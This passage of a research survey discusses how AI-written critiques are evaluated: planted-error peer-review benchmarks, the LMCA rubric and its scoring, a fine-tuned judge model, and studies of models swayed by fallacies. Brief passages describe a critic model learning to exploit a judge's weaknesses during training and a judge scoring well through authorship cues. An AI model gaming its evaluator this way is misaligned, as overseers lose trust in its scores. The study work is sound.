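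Matching a critique to an answer key can introduce scoring errors. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes a GPT-4 tutor that correctly explained a mistake about the sign of a sine but placed it at step 3 instead of step 2, so it got no credit. In an example from *Beyond Imitation* (2026), an author had withdrawn a paper because of an unspecified flaw in Lemma 9. A review criticised Lemma 9, but the judge model did not classify this as an exact match. A looser rule would give credit here, but it could also credit a mistaken objection to the same lemma.

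### Planted errors in research papers

The strongest recent benchmark is *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which measures false alarms as well as errors found. It plants 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involve mathematics, numbers, citations or more general problems, and have three levels of severity. Twelve systems reviewed these papers, as well as clean copies used to measure the false-positive rate. In both fields, three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found.

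One of the twelve systems, SKEPTHICAL, looks up cited papers, checks mathematics with algebra software and runs code to check numbers. Its advantage on citation errors didn't extend to machine learning, where it did about as well as the best single model. The models appear to have learned that field's literature better, so looking papers up may have helped less.

Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. Combining systems improves recall, but it also combines their false alarms, which Litvak didn't count. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper and left no wrong statement to spot.

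Detection rates depend heavily on the errors and the reviewers. *ProReviewer* reports that its best system, which used a small model, found 27% of 115 planted errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) uses 29 errors that led to corrections or retractions of 26 papers in mathematics and computer science, and reports that one call to a model would have caught more than half. *K2-Horizon* (2026) objects that planted errors can be unlike any mistake a researcher would make, a problem that real errors avoid. A language model that plants errors may also choose ones that other language models easily notice.

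### Unlisted errors and trivial points

A "clean" paper has no planted errors but may still contain real ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) points out that a reviewer's objection to an untouched passage may therefore be either invented or correct. The same problem affects software. In *PROBE* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reported 1,707 bugs in five code projects. It found 21% of the 755 bugs on the reference list, but only 10% of its reports matched the list. Some of the other reports may be real bugs that the list lacks, so its true precision could be much higher than 10%.

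A critique may identify a real error that is too minor to mention. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes three models that reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they were given. A spot check found that some of these claims were false and others were true but minor, such as a missing decimal point. A tool can also make mostly useful comments and still miss most errors. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool found only 8% of known defects.

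Nobody can show that a list of flaws in an argument like the letter about the four-day week is complete. The Norham figure counts sick days misleadingly, a council isn't a film company, and the letter leaves out the cost of covering the fifth day, but there may be other flaws. An evaluator can measure recall only against the flaws that someone has thought of. Pooling several critics' objections makes the list longer, but the critics may all miss the same omission, as Litvak's reviewers did. The evaluator also has no flawless version to test for false alarms, because even a good argument for a policy is open to reasonable objections.

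Precision carries over better, since an evaluator can often check a point without knowing every other flaw. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires a critique to include evidence that can be used to check its claim, such as a counterexample or a contradiction. The objection that sick days also fell in neighbouring councils could meet this standard by citing those councils' figures. However, it is easier to establish with evidence whether a point is true than whether it matters. The remark that Lena Hart is an actor could also meet the standard, because it is true and easy to check, but it may do little damage to the argument.

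Planting errors can also work for ordinary arguments. Someone could write a letter that compares Norham council with similar councils, then make a second version without the comparison. A critic should complain about a missing comparison only in the second version. This test requires one known difference between the versions, not a complete list of flaws, and a critic can't pass it by making the same complaint about every letter. The test doesn't score the critic's other points, so someone still has to judge whether those are true and how much they matter.

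## Scoring critiques when there is no answer key

Nobody can list every flaw in a philosophical essay, but an expert can read one objection and rate how much it weakens the essay's argument. The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (LMCA) contains such ratings. Researchers use it mainly to test judge models, by checking whether a model's ratings of the critiques match the experts' ratings.

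*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of a dataset, which had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). The topics include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and the risks of AI. Many of the positions in the first version came from books, blogs, magazines and philosophy coursework.

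Language models wrote about half of the critiques in that version. Cooper and colleagues had models produce many critiques, then picked mostly from those on which their best judge models disagreed. They added some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly. The dataset is therefore harder for judge models than a random sample of machine-written critiques would be.

### Why rate arguments and not conclusions

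LMCA is about what Cooper and colleagues call conceptual questions. These have no correct answer that anyone can look up and no agreed method for finding one, but people can make progress on them by arguing. An example is whether we should always do whatever produces the most well-being overall, as utilitarianism claims.

The project rests on the premise that when a question has no answer key, an argument about it is easier to evaluate than the answer. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, and Bob considers two objections. One is that in some cases most people's moral intuitions depend on more than the consequences. The other is that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Someone with no settled view of utilitarianism can still see that both objections are sensible, that the one about intuitions is more central, and that the one about infinity is harder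 to dispute. Bob's objections are also easier to judge if we know what Alice has already said. For example, if she had limited her claim to finite cases, the infinity objection would hardly matter.

Cooper and colleagues admit they can't give much theoretical justification for the premise. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet opponents often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach the arguments. That is reasonable support, but LMCA's raters have to decide how much of a position an objection refutes, which is harder to agree on than whether the objection is important.

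### The seven ratings

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims attacked were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute the claims it attacks? |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader pin down what the critique means? |
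| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to its argument? |
| Single issue | Does the critique stick to one point? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

A high score for dead weight is bad. The single-issue score isn't meant to measure quality, since a critique can be good whether it makes one point or several.

Multiplying strength by centrality gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. In the rubric's example, the position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z is true if either of them is. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. If X is false, the chance of Z falls to 50%, a drop of one third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique halves the chance of X to 25%, its strength is 0.5, and strength times centrality is 1/6. The chance of Z is then 1 − (0.75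 × 0.5), or 62.5%, which is one sixth lower than 75%.

When the position is an argument, the product measures how much of the argument's support the critique removes. A critique of "My favourite singer says that smoking causes cancer, so it does" could therefore score close to 1 without giving any reason to doubt that smoking causes cancer.

Centrality and strength are less reliable separately than when multiplied together, because it is often unclear which claim a critique attacks. One position in the dataset defends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. One critique gives the example of a voter who likes A slightly more than B and hates C. If C has no chance of winning, she should vote only for A, so she does have to think strategically. Emery Cooper gave this critique a centrality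 of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while Lukas Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Their products are almost the same, 0.34 and 0.32, and both rated the critique 0.35 overall. Cooper and colleagues use only the product when they score judge models.

Failed objections don't reduce the product of centrality and strength. If a critic refutes X and then makes a hopeless attack on Y, the critique attacks everything that supports Z, so its centrality rises from 1/3 to 1 while its strength falls from 1 to 1/3, and the product stays the same. The bad attack counts against correctness instead. To get the overall rating, the rater starts with the product and adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. A complete refutation buried in confused and mistaken prose might get only 0.5.

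### How the rubric treats fallacy charges

Several of the rubric's rules would apply to a critic who relies on naming fallacies. A complaint that would fit almost any text, such as "the position doesn't justify its claims", gets a strength of zero. Singling out one claim as unjustified gets slightly more, especially if the claim is obviously suspect. Explaining why the claim is false should score much higher than either.

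Raters also give little credit for a point that anyone who held the position would already know. Cooper and colleagues call such a point "priced in". If someone supports a policy because of one advantage, the reply that the policy could have disadvantages is worth nothing until the critic names one. A reminder that correlation doesn't prove causation could fail for the same reason, if the author clearly knew that and argued for the causal link anyway.

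Complaints about emotional language usually count as filler unless the critic adds that the author uses the language in place of an argument. This is a useful test for an "appeal to emotion" charge, because the critic has to look for the missing reason as well as the emotive words.

Some rules penalise critics for misreading a position. In one example, the position is that a perfect memory makes AI agents potentially very dangerous, and the critic describes an agent that remembers a lot but isn't dangerous. The critique may be strong against the claim that memory always makes an agent dangerous, but its centrality is very low because nobody made that claim. When a position is ambiguous, raters give extra weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst, so a critic can't do well by refuting only the less charitable reading.

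The rubric also covers fallacies in the critique itself. An appeal to authority adds nothing to a critique's strength, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" scores zero as an objection to dualism, the view that the mind is not physical. The rule makes sense for philosophy, where a reader can examine the experts' reasons directly, but it would be too strict for a dispute about vaccine side effects.

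The dead-weight score is for remarks with no content, such as a complaint that the position ignores the "nuanced complexities" of an issue without saying what they are. Fallacious arguments don't count as dead weight, because the critic is still trying to show that something is wrong. A fallacious critique usually loses marks for strength, and often for correctness, but none of the seven scores records that the critic committed a fallacy.

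The rubric offers less protection against made-up facts. Raters have to check an empirical claim only when checking is easy, and can otherwise go by how likely it seems. This matters little for most arguments about free will, but in a dispute about the four-day week, a critic could score well with a plausible but invented figure for sick days.

### A bad objection to a bad argument

Many philosophers hold that no one can derive a conclusion about what ought to be from premises that only describe what is. One position in LMCA claims to have bridged this gap:

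1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

In the position, both premises are treated as purely descriptive, since one reports a belief and the other states that certain beliefs are true. The objection in one critique, that Premise 1 already contains an "ought", is wrong because Premise 1 is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. People who think Bertie should stay single can accept it, just as someone can accept that a child believes in Santa Claus without believing in him.

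Another critique finds the real problem, which is in Premise 2. For the argument to work, "everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true" has to imply that if she thinks someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a claim about what people ought to do. Three experts rated this critique 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00 overall, and gave the objection to Premise 1 ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05.

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the objection to Premise 1 at 0.9. Its explanation included the point that the premise describes a belief, which is why the objection fails, but also described the premise as containing a hidden moral claim, a "well-known fallacy" in attempts to bridge the gap. Cooper and colleagues describe this as one of the model's largest errors and a fairly typical case of a model reaching the wrong verdict without much thought.

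They measure the size of such errors with a formula that compares the model's ratings with an expert's:

> loss = 0.5|ΔO| + 0.2|Δ(S × C)| + 0.1|ΔT| + 0.1|ΔK| + 0.05|ΔD| + 0.05|ΔI|

Here O is the overall rating, S strength, C centrality, T correctness, K clarity, D dead weight and I single issue. Each |Δ| is the absolute difference between the expert's score and the model's. If the expert gave the critique less than 0.5 for clarity, the formula uses only the overall and clarity scores, weighted equally, because the expert's other scores for a barely intelligible critique may not mean much.

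Cooper's ratings of the objection to Premise 1 give the following result:

| | Cooper | Opus 4 | Difference × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Strength × centrality | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Loss** | | | **0.73** |

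Opus 4's average loss over 933 critiques was 0.242, so this error was about three times as large as usual.

Cooper's correctness score of 0 seems too low. The critique begins by saying that the argument is valid but doesn't bridge the gap. Every rater gave full marks for correctness to the critique of Premise 2, which begins with the same words. Caspar Oesterheld's score of 0.20 for the objection to Premise 1 fits the rubric better. Using that score would lower the loss only to 0.71, because correctness has a small weight.

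Cooper and colleagues also use a measure that depends only on how a model ranks critiques of the same position. If the model puts a pair in the wrong order, its loss is the difference between the expert's overall ratings. If it rates them equally, its loss is half that difference. Cooper rated the two critiques 0 and 1, so a model that rated the objection to Premise 1 higher would lose a full point. A model that rated them 0.90 and 0.95 would lose nothing, even though it rated a worthless objection as excellent. The ranking measure works for choosing the best of several critiques, but not for deciding whether any of them is good enough to use.

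### How far the experts agree

Cooper has rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, so a judge model's score depends heavily on whether it agrees with her. Three other researchers each rated more than 100 of the critiques in the first version. Their losses against her initial ratings, using the formula above, were clearly lower than those of GPT-5, the best model at the time:

| Second rater | Critiques | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss on the same critiques |
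|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

Four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the critique itself, not just because others disagreed. The raters' average losses against the final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards, while GPT-5's was 0.169. The comparison favours the humans because their own ratings are part of the average.

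Some of the initial disagreement came from carelessness. Cooper rechecked nearly all of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, which cut her loss from 0.123 to 0.077. Large differences over correctness often arose because someone had estimated the proportion of true statements by eye and got it wrong.

Other disagreements were harder to resolve. The raters sometimes read a position or a critique differently, or disagreed about how much a critic had to spell out. When a critique was vague, a rater who knew a good objection along those lines might credit it with a point it never quite made. Cooper and colleagues say this often happens with critiques by language models, which can make a correct point and then show in the next sentence that they haven't understood it.

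Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating people. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about whether someone who made this proposal would already have taken that right into account.

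Another critique was of the claim that only other people's actions can make someone unfree. Its objection was that if one person is born without legs and another's government removes their legs at birth, it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper rated it 0.35 and three others rated it between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on how convincing they found the comparison.

These results give the premise some support. The raters agreed closely about the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. But Cooper and colleagues didn't measure how far the same people agreed about conclusions in general, so the results don't show that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. The raters also work on similar questions, and several work together, so Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have disagreed more often about basic intuitions.

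### What a judge model's score can hide

LMCA's main score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The experts' ratings contain some noise, so even an ideal judge wouldn't match them perfectly. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that such a judge would score about 85.

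Correlation does not measure whether ratings are too high overall. Suppose the experts rate three critiques 0, 0.2 and 1, and a model rates them 0.5, 0.6 and 1. The model's rating is always 0.5 plus half the experts' rating, so the correlation is perfect and the model scores 100, even though it rated a worthless critique 0.5.

Raw differences would be a worse basis for scoring. The average overall rating in the 2025 version was a little over 0.3, and only a few leading models had a lower mean squared error than a program that always answered with that average. A model can also reduce its squared error by avoiding extreme ratings, without getting better at telling good critiques from bad.

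A more serious problem is that a judge could score well by recognising who wrote a critique. Cooper and colleagues warn that critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves, in a recognisable style, are almost always strong. They suspect that it would be easy to get a high score in "meaningless ways" by using these differences. The experts weren't told the source of a critique when they rated it, but they could often tell that a language model had written it, which may also have influenced their ratings.

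Comparing critiques of the same position doesn't remove these cues, and many positions aren't suitable for it. In the first version, 163 of the 442 positions had only one rated critique, and many others had only bad ones.

### Rating a new objection

Most of LMCA's published results are about judging critiques, which is a different skill from writing them. Its ratings can also help to evaluate models that write critiques. Cooper and colleagues describe a case in which a position already has three rated critiques and a model writes a fourth. A judge model then rates the new critique after reading the rubric, the three earlier critiques and their ratings.

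The examples show the judge how the experts read the position and how demanding they are. A judge that had seen the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument and their ratings of 0 and 1 would have good reason to reject another attack on Premise 1, even a well-written one. Human labels helped models in a similar way in the benchmark for critical questions.

Cooper and colleagues call the ratings fairly accurate, though their announcement doesn't include a figure. The examples probably help least with new objections to something none of them mentions, which are the objections an evaluator would most like to find. The method also requires some human ratings for each position. An expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, so rating three examples for a new letter would take 15 to 45 minutes.

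### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA with two other tests to form the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and at present only a model's ability to judge critiques counts towards it. The other two tests don't involve critiques:

- ACCoRD, worth 20%, tests whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't say that A and B together are more probable than A alone. The index uses 567 such constraints that the researchers checked by hand.
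- DTBench, also worth 20%, has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, many of them about agents that face copies or accurate predictions of themselves. Random guessing would get 40% of the answers right, according to Epoch AI.

The index is scaled so that random guessing scores 0. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 91, based on a ceiling of 85 on LMCA and 100 on each of the other two components (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91).

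Claude Opus 5 had the highest score as of 10 August 2026, at 73.6 with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Two of the researchers who built the index work at Anthropic, which makes the model. The overall score is limited evidence of how well Opus 5 judges critiques, because a model that scored 100 on both of the other tests would need only 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6.

Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach LMCA's ceiling around August 2027. Models are already close to the ceiling on DTBench, where Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly.

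In 2025, letting models reason at length before they answered made little difference to how well they ranked critiques. It slightly improved Claude Opus 4.1 and made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse. Cooper and colleagues guessed that companies had trained this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and programming, and that it didn't carry over to philosophy. This may be changing. In a small test, a later model, Opus 4.8, had a ranking error of 0.065 when it answered immediately and 0.050 when it reasoned first.

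### A judge trained on the ratings

That test appears in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which describes the LMCA team's attempt to improve a judge by fine-tuning it on expert ratings. The team used Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller open model. It reads a position and a critique and outputs a single digit from 0 to 9, with no written reasoning. The judge's rating is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives 2 a probability of 70% and 3 a probability of 30%, the rating is 2.3.

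This requires less work from experts, who supply only a rating and not a written account of how they reached it. The training target is a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so small errors are penalised less than large ones. If the team had trained the model to match only the average, it could have matched a middling rating by putting half of its probability on 0 and half on 9.

The trained judge had a lower ranking error than the original model on all five splits of the data into training and test sets. It closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team tried longer training on only one split, where the ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after standard training and to 0.053 after four times as many passes through the data.

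Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques. One test set had 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Written by | Critiques | Original model's average rating | Rated 0.9 or higher by original model | Rated 0.9 or higher by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original model scored both groups too high, especially the machine-written critiques. It may have scored fluent, confident writing as if it were good reasoning. The team also deliberately included in LMCA some machine-written critiques that judge models overrated, which could explain part of the difference.

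The team had the critiques reworded to test whether the trained judge had learned to mark down anything that sounds like a language model. The judge kept its advantage over the original model, and its ratings hardly changed, so memorised wording can't explain the improvement. The judge could still rely on features that survive rewording, such as how many points a critique makes or how specific it is.

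The trained judge had mixed results on Mandarin translations, doing worse than the original model on two of the five splits. On the split with longer training, however, its error fell to 0.055, nearly as low as in English.

The team hopes to use judges like this one to train models to write better critiques, but hasn't tried it yet. During training, a model would write many critiques and learn to write more like the ones that scored well. If the judge overrates some kind of bad objection, the model will probably learn to make such objections, and to make far more of them than LMCA contains. The team expects this to be a major challenge. A judge's accuracy on the existing critiques can't show how accurate it would remain during training, because nobody wrote those critiques to exploit its weaknesses.

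## Using fallacy detection to evaluate models that write critiques

In discussing the quiz dataset LOGIC, Cooper and colleagues remark that pointing out a fallacy can count as a form of critique. If so, a fallacy benchmark is already a simple test of critique writing, and it is much cheaper to run than one that needs expert ratings, because a program can check thousands of labels in seconds while an expert has to read and rate each critique. The labels also stay the same from one test to the next, so two laboratories can compare results without hiring the same raters.

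The main objection is that a fallacy label doesn't show how much the fault damages the argument. Other easily run tests may come closer to measuring this. Some questions on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, give an argument and several statements, and ask which statement would refute the argument if true. Cooper and colleagues point out that this is in effect a yes-or-no test of centrality. But choosing an objection from a list is easier than writing one.

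Fallacy scores could be useful even if they measure something different, as long as they predict the quality of a model's critiques. Cooper and colleagues don't test this, and a simple comparison across models would be hard to interpret. In their 2025 ranking of models by how well they judge critiques, newer and larger models generally did better. Those models would probably also do better on a fallacy benchmark, so the two scores could rise together even if the skills were largely unrelated.

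A more informative study would look at one model's critiques of many arguments. If naming the fallacy helps, the model should write better critiques of the arguments it labels correctly. Some arguments are easier than others, so the researchers would also have to compare each critique with other models' critiques of the same argument.

### Scoring the four responses twice

The four responses to the letter about the four-day week show how far the two kinds of score can differ. Response A calls Lena Hart's endorsement an appeal to irrelevant authority, and B calls the Norham sentence *post hoc* reasoning. C objects that sick days fell just as much in neighbouring councils that kept a five-day week. D makes the same objection and explains what evidence would repair the argument.

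Suppose the answer key lists irrelevant authority and *post hoc*, and a response scores 1 if it names either. The centrality and strength ratings below are illustrative and don't come from an expert.

| Response | Names a listed fallacy | Centrality | Strength | Strength × centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| D | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

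Scoring by matching fallacy names gives full marks to the two weakest critiques and none to the two strongest. The critiques were written to contrast with one another, so they show that the scores can disagree but not how often they would.

A more lenient matcher could credit a response that describes the fault behind a label, even if the response never uses the label. C and D would then get credit, because they object that something other than the four-day week may explain the fall. But all four responses would score 1, so the test couldn't distinguish B from C.

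Neither method rewards D for its repair. Under LMCA's rubric, insight and good writing can raise a middling critique's overall score from about 0.5 to 0.6, so a rater might put D slightly ahead of C. But none of the seven ratings measures whether a suggested repair would work.

### Finding planted fallacies

Fallacy labels are more useful when the critic doesn't have to produce them. As in the two-version test described earlier, an evaluator can plant a fallacy in a sound argument, ask for an ordinary critique of each version, and ignore any complaint the critic makes about both. The evaluator keeps the label in their own records and uses it to help check that the test covers a range of errors.

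This gives two scores. The first is the share of planted fallacies for which the critique identifies the faulty step, and the second is the share for which it also explains why that step fails in this argument. Response B would count towards only the first score, and C towards both.

A classifier can recognise texts with planted fallacies by their style instead of their reasoning. Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, had ChatGPT write fallacious counterparts to short arguments from an older dataset. A classifier could tell the two groups apart with over 95% accuracy, far better than detectors usually do on real text. In one printed pair, the original argument against urbanisation just says that it increases pollution, while the counterpart is a full "either … or" sentence about destroying the planet or hindering the economy.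 A classifier could separate texts like these by length or sentence structure, which may explain the high accuracy. To prevent this, the same person or model should write both versions in the same style.

Even with well-matched versions, a critic that ignores the planted fault and raises a more damaging objection will score a miss.

### Staying silent on good arguments

A critic that flags every argument as fallacious will find most of the planted fallacies, so the evaluator must also measure how often it flags good arguments. The matched arguments in Scheme Foils, the test set from Singh and colleagues, are well suited to measuring this.

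The procedure needs two small changes when the critic writes prose. A model told to criticise an argument will usually find something to say, so the instructions should allow it to answer that there is no serious flaw. The evaluator should also count an objection as a false charge only if the argument already answers it. If the letter had cited a researcher who studies working hours in councils, "She isn't an expert on this" would be a false charge. "Who will cover the counter on Fridays?" would not count, because it is a reasonable question to ask about a good argument.

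The wrong-scheme arguments in Scheme Foils are less suitable because the model that filtered them checked that they stayed on topic, kept the right tone and used a different scheme, but not that they were good arguments. Results for three of the eight fallacy types also need more caution. Singh and colleagues say that false dilemma, appeal to nature and appeal to worse problems fit less neatly into Walton's catalogue, so it is less clear which critical question a good version has to answer.

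A critic that never objects to anything gets a perfect score on this test, so the test has to be run alongside the one with planted fallacies. Suppose a critic flags 80% of fallacious arguments. If it also flags 58.9% of good ones, the rate at which the detector from Singh and colleagues flagged matched arguments, a flag is only about 1.4 times as likely when the argument is fallacious (80 ÷ 58.9), and the reader learns little from it. If it flags only 16.6% of good arguments, that detector's rate on ordinary comments, a flag is 4.8 times as likely when the argument is fallacious, which is fairly good evidence.

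### Checking the critique for fallacies

Evaluators can also run a detector on the critique instead of the position. One of the most damaging errors to look for is the straw man, an attack on a claim that the other person never made. In an example from LMCA's rubric, the position is that the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates, resists tactical voting better than first-past-the-post. The critique is that the single transferable vote is more likely to elect extreme candidates. That may be true, but the position was not that the system is better overall, so the critique's centrality is 0.

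The detector needs both the critique and the position it attacks, because a detector given only the critique would find nothing wrong with it. For each objection, it should quote the sentence under attack and indicate whether the position makes that claim. The output is a list of suspect passages for a person to examine.

Subtracting a fixed penalty for each fallacy would be a mistake. If response C ended with a jibe about Lena Hart's films, its objection to the Norham figure would be just as strong. The rubric avoids this mistake by counting bad points against correctness, not against strength times centrality.

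The checker will also raise false alarms. A critic might point out that Hart's company sells advice on moving to a four-day week. This attacks the source, but it is also a good reason to give her endorsement less weight. If the checker has learned to associate such attacks with *ad hominem*, it could penalise one of the better objections to the letter.

### Do fallacies sway evaluators?

Checking critiques for fallacies matters more if fallacies can fool the people and models that rate the critiques. Three studies are relevant, though none tested judges of critiques.

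The oldest is LOGICOM, a benchmark introduced in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023). One model, the persuader, tried to convince another, the debater, of 200 claims about controversial topics, such as whether declawing cats should be illegal. In some debates, a helper model rewrote the persuader's messages to include fallacies. The team ran each debate three times.

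| Debater | Agreed with persuader using ordinary reasoning | Agreed with persuader using fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 37% | 67% |

According to the abstract, fallacies convinced the two models 41% and 69% more often, but the rates in the table give increases of 28% and 81%. Having a helper doesn't by itself explain GPT-4's result, since the reported differences imply that GPT-4 agreed about 40% of the time in a third set of debates, where the helper suggested fair arguments.

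A better explanation is that GPT-4 may have accepted invented facts rather than bad reasoning, since the instructions to the fallacious helper listed "false information" among the fallacies it could use. The rates also seem to include debates in which the model agreed from the start. When GPT-4 initially disagreed, it changed sides only 20% of the time across all three kinds of debate. Changing sides isn't necessarily an error either, because the topics have no agreed answers.

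*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan et al., 2026) avoids the last problem by using 1,952 questions with checkable answers. Its benchmark, LoFa, first checks that the model knows the answer, for example that oxygen is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust. It then states a false answer, silicon, without argument. If the model doesn't accept it, the test presents up to three fallacious arguments for silicon, such as that sand is mostly silicon dioxide. The score is the share of these cases in which the model never switches to a wrong answer. Expressing uncertainty counts as resisting.

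Suppose a model knows 90 answers out of 100 and accepts the false claim in ten of those cases, which leaves 80. If, after three arguments, it is still right in 60 of those 80 cases and unsure in four others, its score is 64 ÷ 80, or 80%.

On one set of questions, GPT-4 resisted 85% of red-herring attacks but only 39% of appeals to authority. On the other three sets, it resisted between 71% and 79% of appeals to authority, so the 39% isn't typical. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step on the first set raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points, but slightly lowered it for appeals to authority. Larger Llama 3.1 models did better than smaller ones, with averages rising from 60% to 77%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

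LoFa doesn't separate the effect of fallacies from the effect of false evidence either. Another model invented supporting "facts" for each false answer, and the arguments could use them. Shen and colleagues attribute the models' mistakes to the fallacies because the models had already resisted the bare claim. But a claim with invented evidence is more persuasive than a claim with none, even if the reasoning is good. To separate the two effects, LoFa would also need to test non-fallacious arguments built on the same invented facts.

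The evidence on human readers comes from *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025), in which language models added emotional language to fallacies from LOGIC while trying to keep the reasoning the same. One original argument is that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. The new version adds an invitation to imagine the joy of watching them play.

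People were 5.5% less accurate at judging whether the emotional versions were fallacious, and their F1 score for naming the fallacy fell by 14.5%. Both drops are relative, so an accuracy of 80% would fall to about 76%. The emotional versions were only slightly more convincing on average. People detected fallacies better when they felt enjoyment than when they felt fear or sadness.

Some of the drop may come from changes to the arguments. In a trial of the method, the models preserved the original reasoning in 89% of cases, and Chen and colleagues then used the models and techniques that worked best. But in one printed example, a story about exploring a haunted hotel claims that the explorers captured "compelling evidence" of the paranormal, which is a new premise as well as an emotional appeal.

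These studies give evaluators reason to test their judge models directly. For example, evaluators could add "Several professors of management agree" to response B and see whether its rating rises, which it shouldn't under LMCA's rubric. They could also add an equally long but neutral sentence to a second copy of B to check whether the judge merely prefers longer critiques. The average rise over many such critiques would measure how much appeals to authority distort the judge's ratings.

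### Training on fallacies

Developers can also use fallacies to train a model. Mouchel and colleagues did this for short arguments with a method called fallacy-informed preference optimisation, or FIPO. Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of texts so that it becomes more likely to produce the better one. The better texts were 1,968 arguments of 5 to 20 words. ChatGPT wrote four fallacious counterparts to each, which gave 7,872 pairs covering 13 fallacy types.

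FIPO adds a second task. A small classifier attached to the model has to label the better argument "not a fallacy" and name the type of fallacy in the worse one. The training process minimises the sum of two losses:

> L = L<sub>preference</sub> + λL<sub>class</sub>, where L<sub>class</sub> = −(w<sub>0</sub> log p<sub>0</sub> + w<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the classifier gives to "not a fallacy" for the better argument, and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability it gives to the correct type *k* for the worse one. The weight *w<sub>k</sub>* is that type's share of the training data, so mistakes about common fallacies increase the loss more, and *w*<sub>0</sub> equals the smallest of these shares. Faulty generalisation makes up 18% of the data. When it is the correct label, the loss is 0.22 if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.3, and 0.02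 if the probability is 0.9. λ controls how much the classification task matters.

GPT-4 then looked for fallacies in the arguments that the trained models wrote on 400 test topics. It found them in 17% of the arguments from a FIPO-trained Llama-2, compared with 34.5% for a version trained only to imitate the good arguments. For Mistral, another small open model, the rates were 19.5% and 32.5%. Preference optimisation without the classifier gave rates of 28% for Llama-2 and 30% for Mistral.

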